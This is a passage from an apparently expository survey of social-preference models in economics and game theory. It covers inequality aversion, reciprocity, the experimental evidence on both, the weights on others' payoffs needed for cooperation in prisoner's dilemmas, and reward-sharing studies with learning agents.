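A fixed weight on the other player's payoff can explain the behavior of either dictators or responders, but not both. Sobel shows that a responder whose weight on the proposer's payoff is −v will reject any share below v/(1 + v). With v = 0.5, she rejects anything less than a third. But the same person would give nothing as a dictator, and a person with a positive weight would never reject an offer. Even a positive weight explains little giving, because a dictator whose weight is below 1 keeps everything.

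### Dislike of inequality

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that the weight depends on who has more. In their two-player formula, Ann's utility is

x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0).

Here a measures how much Ann dislikes being behind, and b how much she dislikes being ahead. They assumed that 0 ≤ b < 1 and b ≤ a. Her weight on Bob's payoff is positive when she is ahead, at b/(1 − b), and negative when she is behind, at −a/(1 + a). She will therefore pay to help someone poorer and to hurt someone richer.

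Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share s, below one half. If she accepts, she gets s and is behind by 1 − 2s, so her utility is s − a(1 − 2s), where a is the weight she puts on being behind. If she rejects, her utility is 0. She accepts only if s is at least a/(1 + 2a), which is one third when a = 1. This threshold is below one half for every a, so she never rejects an equal split.

Fehr and Schmidt chose values of a and b to match earlier ultimatum experiments. Their calibration, as set out in Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), sets a at 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for the remaining 10%. As responders, the first group accepts any offer, and the others accept offers of at least a quarter, a third and four ninths of the sum respectively. A selfish proposer who knows these percentages does best by offering a third.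 Nine in ten responders accept it, so the proposer expects to keep 60% of the sum on average, compared with 56% from offering four ninths, which everyone accepts.

The calibration also sets b at 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. Proposers with a b of 0.25 do best by offering four ninths, and those with 0.6 by offering half. The average offer would be 43%, close to the observed 40%, as expected because the numbers were chosen to fit this game. But responders would reject only about 3% of offers, compared with the 16% they actually reject. This gap may arise because real proposers misjudge what responders will accept.

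The formula predicts behavior less well in the dictator game. Each dollar the dictator gives away costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so she gives nothing if b is below one half and splits equally if it is above. Real players often choose something in between. The formula can account for this if the dislike of inequality grows faster than the gap, but that requires extra parameters.

The model's greatest success is explaining why people who reject unfair offers can look selfish in a market. Suppose a proposer faces two responders and offers only 3 out of 100. If only one accepts, she gets the 3. If both accept, chance decides between them, and if both refuse, nobody gets anything. With three players, the formula averages the gaps to the other two. Suppose Ann, one of the responders, expects the other to accept. If she refuses, she ends up 97 behind the proposer and 3 behind the other responder,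 so her utility is −50a. If she accepts and wins the draw, it is 3 − 47a − 1.5b, and if she accepts and loses, it is still −50a. Winning is better by 3 + 3a − 1.5b, which is positive for all values of a and b that the model allows. She therefore accepts however much she hates inequality, because refusing would not prevent it. Fehr and Charness cite experiments in which competing responders rejected far fewer unequal offers, and in which their behaviour depended largely on their beliefs about each other.

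Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a similar model in 2000, in which a player cares about her own payoff and her share of the total, and prefers that share to equal the average. The two models give much the same results with two players but can differ with three. If Ann has 5, she has a third of the total whether the others have 5 each or 9 and 1, so in Bolton and Ockenfels's model she is indifferent between the two. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she loses 2a + 2b when the others have 9 and 1, because she dislikes being behind one person and ahead of the other.

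Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates of a and b from 40 articles. The mean of a, the aversion to being behind, was 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642), and the mean of b, the aversion to being ahead, was 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). A person with these average values gives another's dollar a weight of about 0.49 relative to her own when she is ahead and −0.32 when she is behind. As a responder in the ultimatum game, she rejects offers below 24% of the total.

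The individual estimates vary considerably. About 40% of the estimates of a were zero or negative, and a was larger than b in only 57 of the 140 pairs, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that a is never smaller than b. When Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for possible publication bias, the order of the averages reversed, to 0.340 for a (being behind) and 0.400 for b (being ahead), but they found no compelling evidence of such bias.

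The estimates also depend on the task. In a slightly larger version of the dataset reported by Fehr and Charness, average aversion to being behind was 0.27 in dictator experiments and 0.73 in strategic games, while average aversion to being ahead was 0.39 and 0.21, respectively. If a and b measured only a taste for equal outcomes, the task should not matter this much. Responders in strategic games may also be angry with the proposer, and in a model based only on outcomes, that anger shows up as a dislike of being behind.

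### Raising the total and helping the worst-off

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin argued in 2002 that people care less about equality than about the total and about whoever has least. In the two-player version of their model, Ann's utility is

(1 − λ)x + λ[δ × min(x, y) + (1 − δ)(x + y)].

Here λ is her concern for the welfare of the pair, and δ is the share of that concern that goes to the worse-off player's payoff, with the rest going to the total. The weight on Bob's payoff is therefore λ(1 − δ) when he has more than she does and λ/(1 − λδ) when he has less. If λ and δ are both 0.5, the weights are 0.25 and 0.67. Like Fehr and Schmidt's Ann, she cares more about Bob when he is poorer, but she never wants to reduce his payoff because he is richer.

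An experiment with about 220 students tested how people choose between payoffs for themselves and another person. In one choice, 69% preferred 400 for themselves and 750 for the other person to 400 each. Helping cost them nothing, so even selfish people could have made this choice. In another, half preferred 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person to 400 each. They gave up 25 to give the other person 350 more, even though this left them behind. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, nobody who dislikes being behind would do this.

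Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reached similar conclusions in 2004 with about 380 economics and business students. But Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that students of other subjects put much more weight on equality. The dispute was partly about whom the experimenters had recruited. Fehr and Charness had each helped develop one of the rival models before they reviewed this evidence together.

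The standard dictator game cannot separate concern for the other person from dislike of inequality, because every dollar given both helps the other person and narrows the gap. To separate them, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose between two pairs of payoffs for themselves and a stranger, with each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5. They compared 526 possible utility formulas. In the best one, most people gave the stranger's payoff a positive weight, but weighted their own about nine times as much. The stranger's weight is much smaller than the 0.49 above, partly because this formula counts the dislike of inequality separately. The study also found that people disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

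### What outcomes alone cannot explain

People care how sums of money came about, but all of these models give Ann the same preferences over two sums regardless. Fehr and Charness recount that dictators keep more if they earned the money or won their role in a quiz, and give more if the recipient helped to earn it.

In an experiment that Alexander Cappelen and colleagues published in 2007, pairs of people chose how much to invest, and a random draw gave each person a high or low rate of return. One of them then divided the proceeds. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of people thought an equal split was fair, 38.1% favored a split in proportion to what each had invested, and 18.4% favored a split in proportion to what each had produced, including the effect of luck. Someone who gives little may therefore believe that a small share is fair. So Cappelen and colleagues measured a person's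 discomfort by how far a division was from the one that person considered fair, whereas Fehr and Schmidt had measured it by the distance from an equal split.

The effect of intentions is harder to explain by preferences over outcomes. In a 2003 experiment by Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, a proposer could offer either 8 for himself and 2 for the responder, or 5 each. Responders rejected the 8–2 split 44% of the time, but only 18% of the time when the proposer had no alternative to it. Each response led to the same payoffs in both versions, so no preference over outcomes alone can explain the difference.

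A 2002 experiment by Theo Offerman shows the same thing more starkly. Another player or a random device made a choice that either helped or hurt the responder, who could then pay one unit to raise or lower the other player's payoff by four. After a hurtful choice, 83% of responders retaliated if the player had made it and 17% if the device had. After a helpful choice, 75% rewarded the player if the player had made it and 50% if the device had, but this difference was not statistically significant, with only 12 observations. Responders were also angrier when a hurtful choice was deliberate, whereas helpful choices pleased them about equally either way.

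Rabin had published a model of such behaviour in 1993. It uses the theory of psychological games, developed by John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, in which a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as on what happens. In a simplified form, Ann's utility is

x + k × (Bob's kindness to her, as she sees it) × (her kindness to Bob).

The weight k measures how much fairness matters to Ann. A player's kindness is the payoff he gives the other player minus the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given. The product of the two players' kindnesses is positive when both are kind or both are unkind, so Ann gains by returning either kindness or unkindness.

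In this model, if the proposer offers 2 when he could have offered 5, and expects the responder to accept either, the midpoint is 3.5 and his kindness is −1.5. Accepting gives him 8 and rejecting gives him 0, so her kindness is 4 if she accepts and −4 if she rejects. Accepting is then worth 2 − 6k to her and rejecting is worth 6k, so she rejects if k is above 1/6. If he had no choice, his kindness is 0 and she accepts whatever the value of k. The model therefore explains why rejections fall when the proposer has no choice, but not why 18% of responders still reject the offer. Falk and Fischbacher later combined reciprocity with a dislike of inequality, which can account for both.

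Reciprocity can create new equilibria because each player's concern for the other depends on what she expects the other to do. It can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the dilemma, but Sobel shows that it can also hurt the players in the meeting game. Suppose each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.8 if they expect to meet and −0.8 if they expect to miss each other. If Ann expects to be at the café while Bob is at the park, and thinks he is missing her on purpose, joining him would give her 1 and him 2. She values that at 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so she would rather stay at the café and get 0. Bob reasons the same way, so they keep missing each other out of resentment.

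David Levine's 1998 model does without beliefs about intentions. Each player has a fixed degree of altruism, which may be negative, and Ann's weight on Bob's payoff is

(her altruism + h × his altruism) / (1 + h).

If her own altruism is 0 and h is 0.5, she gives a weight of 0.2 to a man whose altruism is 0.6 and −0.2 to one whose altruism is −0.6. She cannot observe a man's altruism, so she infers it from what he does. Offering 2 when he could have offered 5 suggests that he has little altruism, but she learns nothing from an offer he could not avoid. In this model she rewards him for being a kind person, whereas in Rabin's she rewards him for treating her kindly.

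These models explain more than the models of outcomes, but they are harder to refute. Sobel notes that without restrictions on how the weight responds to behaviour, the theory makes few definite predictions. The theory also has some odd equilibria. In Rabin's model, a proposer may offer 2 knowing that the responder will reject it, because each takes the other to be hostile. Fehr and Charness add that experimenters have usually decided which acts are kind instead of asking the participants. If workers do not see a high wage as kind, for example, their failure to reward it is not evidence against reciprocity.

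### One act, several explanations

Sobel uses an invented executive, Paul, to illustrate a more general difficulty, which is that the same behavior can fit several motives. Paul's boss, Marsha, fires him after more than ten years, and he destroys company documents and sabotages its files until he is caught. Paul may have interdependent preferences and, now that he is poorer, want Marsha to have less. He may be showing intrinsic reciprocity, wanting to hurt her because she treated him badly. Or he may be acting out of long-run self-interest, building a reputation as someone unwise to cross. Responding to kindness or unkindness for the sake of later gain is called instrumental reciprocity.

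Each explanation predicts different conditions under which Paul would do less damage. If he wants a reputation, he should do less when he is close to retirement, and he should want people to know that he did it. If he is reciprocating, he should do less if Marsha had no choice or treated him well beforehand. If he cares about how much each of them has, he should do less if Marsha also lost money. Sobel warns that such tests apply only to a particular version of each explanation. He writes that "rejecting a model is easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible", because a determined theorist can usually adapt a favourite approach to fit the facts.

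Laboratory experiments can rule out some explanations, such as concern for reputation, by having strangers interact once and anonymously. To separate reciprocity from concern about outcomes, experimenters keep the payoffs the same and change who chose them. In James Cox's 2004 trust experiment, people received $10 and could send some of it to a partner, who received three times the amount sent and could return any part. In another version, the experimenter imposed the same transfers. Partners returned more when the sender had chosen the transfer, and the difference was largest after large transfers.

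Experiments on wages are less consistent. Charness compared wages set by an employer with wages set at random. Workers put in more effort for higher wages in both cases, but they put in less effort for a low wage when the employer had chosen it than when it was random. An employer's choice of a high wage had no clear effect of this kind. In a later experiment, in 2002, Charness and Ernan Haruvy found that effort rose with the wage when the employer set it but hardly changed otherwise.

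Outside the laboratory, researchers can test why people give to charity by looking at how donors respond to each other's gifts. If donors care about how much the poor receive, they should give less when others give more. If they enjoy the act of giving, which economists call a warm glow, others' gifts should not affect how much they give. If they feel obliged to do their part, they should give more when others do. Sobel cites evidence that donors do give more when others give more, which counts against the simplest versions of altruism and warm glow.

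Even a well-controlled experiment does not show everything a person cares about. A participant who wants to help the poor might keep as much money as she can in the laboratory, then give it to people who need it more than a fellow student does. Sobel says experiments may therefore overstate selfishness, although they may also understate it if participants want to impress the experimenter.

### Kindness or confusion?

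Some cooperation may come from mistakes rather than from preferences about others' outcomes. In a public-goods game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, and nobody can contribute less than that, so any mistake by a selfish player looks like generosity. Contributions usually fall as a game is repeated and are often very low in the last round, as we would expect if people were learning which choice earns them the most.

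In 1995, James Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion in public goods games. In one version, he paid people according to how their earnings ranked, so contributing could no longer benefit the group as a whole. Comparing this with the ordinary game, he estimated that about three quarters of participants cooperated, about half of them because they were confused and the rest despite understanding the incentives. Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey found evidence of a warm glow from giving in 1997, but Sobel thinks their design convincingly showed that apparent altruism resulted from mistakes. In a 2016 study by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues, people who seemed to match others' contributions out of fairness also matched those of computers, which could not benefit.

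The best reply to the objection that players are confused comes from simpler experiments. Fehr and Charness point out that a dictator, or a responder with an offer in front of her, can easily see which choice earns her the most money. Confusion also fails to explain why responders punish a deliberate hurtful choice five times as often as a random one, since the arithmetic is the same in both cases. These games therefore provide strong evidence for social preferences, but contributions to a public good are a poor measure of how strong those preferences are.

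### Different kinds of people

The averages combine people who differ widely. In 2015, Rudolf Kerschbamer devised a test that sorts people by a series of choices between an equal split and an alternative that gives the chooser more or less than the other person. Fehr and Charness collected results from this test and from three studies in which an algorithm grouped people by their choices, with no preset number of types.

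| Type | Students, Kerschbamer's test | General population, Kerschbamer's test | General population, grouped by algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% | 30–34% |
| Averse to inequality | 7–12% | 23–68% | 37–51% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% | No separate group |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% | 15–33% |

In the table, selfish people are a minority in every sample from the general population but more than half of some student groups. Many of the experiments behind the models used students and so probably understate how much most people care about others, and especially about equality. The type of concern also varies between countries. The test classed 47% of Danes as altruistic but only 12 to 13% of Germans, and it classed most Germans as averse to inequality.

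A person's type may also depend on the game. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) had groups of five play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, with some players unsure of their place in the order. Each could see how many of the one or two players just before them had cooperated. In theory, even a selfish player may cooperate here to encourage those who follow. About 30% of participants fitted that theory, and most of the rest simply defected. In an earlier public-goods game with the same arrangement, run by two of the same researchers, about 25% fitted the theory, but most people cooperated if others did and only a few never contributed. The difference suggests that the share of free-riders in one game is a poor guide to the share in another.

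The mix of selfish and fair-minded players matters because people respond to what they expect of others. Selfish proposers make generous offers if they fear that a fair-minded responder will refuse a low one. Fair-minded responders accept a very low offer when they expect a selfish rival to accept it.

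## How much concern for others does cooperation need?

Suppose Ann and Bob each put the same weight r on the other's payoff, and both know it. Each player's utility in the example dilemma is then their own payoff plus r times the other's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3 + 3r, 3 + 3r | 5r, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 5r | 1 + r, 1 + r |

If Bob cooperates, Ann does better by cooperating when 3 + 3r is more than 5, so r must be above 2/3. If Bob defects, she does better by cooperating when 5r is more than 1 + r, so r must be above 1/4. Defection is therefore still dominant when r is below 1/4, while cooperation is dominant and the dilemma disappears when r is above 2/3.

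When r is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. With r = 1/2, Ann's utility against a cooperator is 5 if she defects and 4.5 if she cooperates, but against a defector it is 1.5 if she defects and 2.5 if she cooperates. These are the incentives in Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. In the two equilibria without randomising, one player cooperates and the other defects. Their material payoffs then total 5, compared with 2 under mutual defection, but the cooperator gets 0 instead of 1. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r). With r = 1/2, this probability is 2/3 and each player's average material payoff is about 2.56.

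Li (2016), in *Interdependent Relationships in Game Theory*, analyzed this dilemma for players whose weights may differ. Suppose Ann is a moderate altruist with a weight of 1/2, and Bob knows it. If Bob is selfish, with a weight below 1/4, he will defect whatever she does, so she gives way and cooperates. If he is generous, with a weight above 2/3, he will cooperate whatever she does, so she takes advantage of him and defects.

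The pattern changes if a lone defector gets 4, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each player gets 3 when both cooperate or 2 when both defect. If Bob cooperates, Ann prefers to cooperate when 3 + 3r is more than 4, so r must be above 1/3. If he defects, she prefers to cooperate when 4r is more than 2 + 2r, so r must be above 1. When r is between 1/3 and 1, each prefers to do what the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. With r = 1/2, Ann cooperates only if she thinks Bob is at least 2/3 likely to do so.

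The difference comes from two temptations, what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator and what she gains by defecting against a defector. In each case, defecting harms the other player by the gap between a lone defector's and a lone cooperator's payoffs, minus the temptation. The weight she needs is the temptation divided by that harm.

| | Example dilemma | 4-3-2-0 dilemma |
|---|---|---|
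| Temptation against a cooperator | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Weight needed to resist it | 2/(5 − 2) = 2/3 | 1/(4 − 1) = 1/3 |
| Temptation against a defector | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Weight needed to resist it | 1/(5 − 1) = 1/4 | 2/(4 − 2) = 1 |
| Game at weights in between | Chicken | Stag hunt |

Overcoming the larger temptation to defect always requires a larger weight on the other player's payoff. If the temptation is larger against a cooperator, intermediate weights produce Chicken. If it is larger against a defector, they produce a stag hunt. If the two temptations are equal, both have the same threshold weight.

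Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017) proved in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of any symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma once both players give the other's payoff enough weight to prefer cooperating with a cooperator. They also claim that such weights select the outcome with the highest total payoff. This is too strong for the 4-3-2-0 dilemma, where mutual defection remains an equilibrium until the weight r reaches 1.

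### When players dislike inequality

Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives a different result, because the weight on the other player's payoff turns negative when one falls behind. In the example dilemma, a lone defector is 5 ahead, so her utility is 5 − 5b, where b is her dislike of being ahead. Mutual cooperation leaves the players equal and gives her 3, so she has no reason to defect against a cooperator if b is at least 2/5. Hashidate (2026) shows in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* that, in general, b must be at least the gain from defecting against a cooperator divided by the gap between a lone defector's and a lone cooperator's payoffs. When a player is ahead, a b of 2/5 is equivalent to a weight of 2/3 on the other's payoff, the same weight as before.

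Against a defector, however, cooperating leaves her 5 behind. Her utility is then −5a, where a is her dislike of being behind, while defecting gives her 1. She therefore defects however large a is, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Inequality aversion turns the example dilemma into a stag hunt, whereas a fixed weight would first turn it into Chicken and then remove the dilemma. Players also need a great deal of trust to cooperate. With a = 1 and b = 0.6, Ann cooperates only if she thinks Bob is at least 6/7 likely to do so.

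In Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, 40% of people have a b above the threshold of 2/5. Nunnari and Pozzi's average estimate, 0.331, is below that threshold, but their estimate corrected for possible publication bias, 0.400, just meets it. Charness and Rabin's model is more favourable to cooperation because its weights stay positive. With the weights from the earlier example, 2/3 when ahead and 1/4 when behind, a player is exactly indifferent in both cases, and slightly more concern makes cooperation dominant.

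### Selfishness level and self-interest level

In 2014, Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer proposed a measure of how much concern a game requires, called the selfishness level. Suppose each player receives, on top of her own payoff, α times the players' total payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total is an equilibrium without randomising. In the example dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 6α to each player, and defecting alone is worth 5 + 5α to the defector, so the selfishness level is 2. A player who adds α times the total counts her own payoff 1 + α times and the other's α times, so r = α/(1 + α), and a selfishness level of 2 is equivalent to a weight of 2/3.

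Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that anyone using this approach to resolve real dilemmas would still need a source for the extra reward. Their own measure, the self-interest level, uses only the game's existing payoffs. Each player keeps a share s of her own payoff and gives the rest to the other player. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is dominant, counting ties in favour of cooperation.

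In the example dilemma, if Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 after the transfers by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so she has no reason to defect if s is at most 3/5. If Bob defects, she gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she has no reason to defect if s is at most 4/5. Both conditions hold for s up to 3/5, which is the self-interest level. The table shows the payoffs after each player has given away two fifths.

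| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Ann is now indifferent if Bob cooperates and prefers to cooperate if he defects. If they kept slightly less than 3/5, she would prefer to cooperate either way. Keeping a share s gives the other's payoff a weight of (1 − s)/s relative to one's own, which is again 2/3 when s is 3/5. Willis and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 4, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting in this game gains a player 1 whether the other cooperates or defects, so both conditions give the same limit of 3/4, which is the self-interest level they report and corresponds to a weight of 1/3.

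The two measures can disagree because the selfishness level only requires a good outcome to be an equilibrium, whereas the self-interest level requires cooperation to be dominant. The 4-3-2-0 dilemma has a selfishness level of 1/2, or r = 1/3, but two players with that weight may still both defect. Cooperation is strictly dominant only if each player keeps less than half of her own payoff. Willis and colleagues do not count this game as a social dilemma because they require every act of cooperation to raise the total payoff, and here the total stays at 4 when one of two defectors starts to cooperate.

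They defend the stricter requirement with a three-player game in which the total payoff is highest when exactly one player defects. If each player keeps 3/5 and divides the rest equally between the other two, all three outcomes with a single defector are equilibria, but the players still have to work out which of them should defect. The players can make one of these outcomes dominant by choosing the defector in advance and directing their transfers to suit that choice, but each then keeps only 3/11.

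An agreement to share payoffs does not require kindness. Two selfish players in the example dilemma would get 1 each without an agreement and 3 each if they agreed to keep a little under 3/5 of their own payoffs. They would need a currency that both value equally and a way to enforce the agreement. A player who expects the other to cooperate anyway may still have no reason to agree. In Willis and colleagues' version of Chicken, such a player can get 4 by defecting but would get only 3 under the agreement. The players may also gain at the expense of others, as when firms collude.

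### Larger groups

Willis and colleagues also build dilemmas for any number of players by linking pairs who play the two-player game. In the simplest versions, defecting earns a player 1, and cooperating gives the others 3 in total. Suppose each of n players keeps a share s of her payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. A defector keeps s of her extra 1, while a cooperator gets back a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of the 3 she gives the others. A player therefore does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting when s is no more than 3/(n + 2). Players can keep up to 3/4 of their payoff in a pair, 1/4 in a group of ten and about 3% in a group of a hundred.

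However, the weight that a player must put on each other person's payoff stays at 1/3 in a group of any size, as long as cooperating still brings the others 3 in total. An altruist therefore needs no more concern for any one person in a large group than in a pair. But a selfish player can get that weight only through transfers, and she must give up more of her own payoff as the number of people she shares with grows.

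Players can often keep more by giving only to those whose cooperation helps them. Willis and colleagues use the term "general self-interest level" for the largest share that everyone can keep this way. For groups of ten, the table compares this level with what players can keep under equal sharing.

| Who benefits when a player cooperates | Share kept with equal sharing | Share kept with the best-aimed transfers |
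|---|---|---|
| One other player, in a circle | 25% | 75% |
| All the others equally | 25% | 25% |
| Everyone, but near neighbours in a circle most | 25% | 44% |
| One central player, who in turn benefits everyone else | 25% | 25% |

When cooperation helps only the next player in a circle, each player gives a quarter of her payoff to the one whose cooperation helps her, however large the circle is. When near neighbours benefit most, players give only to the neighbours on either side, and the share they can keep never falls below 3/7. Giving only to neighbours does not help when cooperation benefits everyone equally, because each recipient gains so little that all of them must reward the cooperator. In the arrangement with a central player, that player is the limiting factor because she has to give all the others a reason to cooperate.

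Calculating the best transfers becomes slow as groups grow, because it means checking every player's temptation against every combination of the others' actions. On a laptop, it took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17.

### Games with many steps

Fishing a shared stock involves many decisions, and each catch changes what is left for the next. Researchers represent such situations as Markov games, in which the players' actions at each step affect the state of the game at the next. These games are usually too complex for a payoff table, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level by training software agents. They first trained the agents to maximise their own rewards, then made them share more and more of those rewards, training them further at each stage. The estimate is the largest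 share the agents could keep without the group's total reward being statistically worse than the best total observed. The researchers started with selfish agents to check that sharing could end an established pattern of defection.

The experiments used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for testing groups of learning agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a polluted river.

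| Environment | Share of reward each agent can keep | Equivalent weight on each other agent's reward | Group reward just above the level | Group reward at the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 | 295 | 540 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 4,173 | 4,613 |

The agents can keep less than a third of their rewards because each shares with six others. The weights are within the range that matters for two players in the example dilemma. In one Clean Up run, three agents at first cleaned the river only until apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so all its reward came from the others' harvests.

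The third environment, Externality Mushrooms, was not a dilemma by the researchers' definition, because sharing rewards did not raise the total. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating green ones, because it is also rewarded when others eat the new ones. Agents trained from the start in a full group failed to learn this and ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. Poor results in a group of learning agents therefore do not prove that their incentives conflict.

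The estimates are rough. They come from five training runs per environment, and the Clean Up figure depends on a lenient cutoff for statistical significance. The researchers treated p-values below 0.1 as evidence of a difference, and the p-value for a share of 0.29 was 0.06. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, the Clean Up estimate would have been 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. Agents that had not first settled into selfish play also learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more than the estimated level. The best total is only the best that training found, and in Commons Harvest one agent alone collected more than a group of seven cooperating agents.

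### When players do not know each other's weights

People rarely know how much a stranger cares about them. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability q. In the example dilemma, defecting raises her expected payoff by 1 + q and lowers Bob's by 4 − q, so she cooperates if the weight she puts on his payoff is above (1 + q)/(4 − q). This cutoff rises from 1/4 when she is sure he will defect to 2/3 when she is sure he will cooperate, so trusting Bob makes her less willing to cooperate. In the 4-3-2-0 dilemma, the cutoff is (2 − q)/(2 + q), which falls from 1 to 1/3, so trusting him makes her more willing.

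Cooperation can therefore depend on a mistaken belief. In a case described by Li, two players of the example dilemma each have a weight of 1/3 but believe the other's is 1/5. Each expects the other to defect, so both cooperate. Li notes that after one round they would realise they had underestimated each other. This could end their cooperation, because a player with a weight of 1/3 who expects the other to cooperate again gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating.

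Hashidate asks what happens when players know how weights vary in the population but not the weight of the person they face. In equilibrium, the proportion of people who cooperate must match what everyone expects. If weights in the example dilemma are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, there is one symmetric equilibrium, in which the 54% of people with weights above about 0.44 cooperate. If weights in the 4-3-2-0 dilemma are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, there are two symmetric equilibria. In one, everyone expects defection and nobody cooperates. In the other, everyone expects cooperation and everyone cooperates.

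Hashidate concludes that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other. But beliefs only matter for people whose weights lie between the two thresholds, and this example puts everyone there. The equilibrium with no cooperation is also fragile, because if people expected even a few others to cooperate, more than that few would, and cooperation would spread. If a fifth of the population is selfish and the rest have the same spread of weights as before, the cooperation rate in the cooperative equilibrium falls from 100% to 40%. If a third is selfish, that equilibrium disappears. Kerschbamer's test classed 29% to 58% of students as selfish.

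Hashidate also argues that doubt can undo cooperation. A player who does not trust her estimate of other people may guard against the worst case, in which they care little about her and will probably defect. In the 4-3-2-0 dilemma, this raises the weight she needs in order to cooperate. But Hashidate's numerical example uses payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, for which the cutoff formula implies that doubt lowers the required weight. A player needs a weight of 1 if she is sure the other will cooperate, but only 1/9 if she is sure he will defect. Doubt still reduces cooperation in the example because Hashidate uses what the paper acknowledges is an approximation, which ignores how the other player responds.

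Hashidate cites an experiment, published in 2016 by Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini, that allows a rough check of the thresholds. A lone defector got 7, a lone cooperator got 1, and each player got 2 if both defected. The payoff for mutual cooperation varied from 3 to 6. The fourth column in the table is the weight a player would need if she correctly expected the cooperation rate in the last column.

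| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Weight needed against a cooperator | Weight needed against a defector | Weight needed with correct expectations | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |

As the theory predicts, people cooperated more when it took less concern for the other player to resist the temptation to defect against a cooperator. In the last row, beliefs should not matter, so if fixed weights fully explained the results, about 60% of people would have a weight above 0.2. The first two rows fit less well, because cooperation rose from 23% to 34% although the weight needed hardly changed. Some of the difference may be chance, but players may also have misjudged each other, or a higher reward for cooperating together may have made them care more about a partner they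 expected to cooperate.

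## When does concern for others make everyone worse off?

Suppose Ann can give up some of her own payoff to raise Bob's, and nothing Bob does affects how much she loses or he gains. The more she cares about him, the more often she will help. As long as she does not value his payoff above her own, she helps only when he gains more than she loses, so her concern never lowers their total payoff.

In most games, though, Ann's best action depends on what Bob does. When players start to care more about each other, their best responses change, each reacts to the other's new behaviour, and these reactions can do more harm than the kindness does good. This cannot happen to the two gardeners, even if they are fond of each other, because their actions do not affect each other's harvests and their equilibrium is Pareto optimal.

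In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) studied groups in which every player adds r times the sum of everyone else's material payoffs to her own. He compared groups with different values of r and found that two selfish players can end up with higher material payoffs than two mildly caring ones, and two who resent each other can do better still, even in a symmetric game with only one equilibrium.

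### Two firms with two equilibria

In one of his examples, two firms produce the same good at no cost and choose their outputs at the same time. If their total output is Q, the price is

[(Q + 0.4) × ln(Q + 1.4)]^(−3/2),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The price falls steeply at first and then levels off. A firm's profit is its output times the price. With r = 1 the firms would act as a monopoly and earn more, but a little concern does not always help. When r is close to 0, there are two equilibria, one with low output and one with high output, and in each the two firms produce the same amount. Solving the example for three values of r gives these results for each firm:

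| Weight r | Low-output equilibrium: output | Profit | High-output equilibrium: output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.74 | 0.114 | 2.50 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 1.26 | 0.159 | 3.89 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.268 | 13.4 | 0.015 |

Raising r from 0 to 0.05 increases profits by about 70% in the low-output equilibrium and cuts them by about 70% in the high-output one. Slight spite has the opposite effects.

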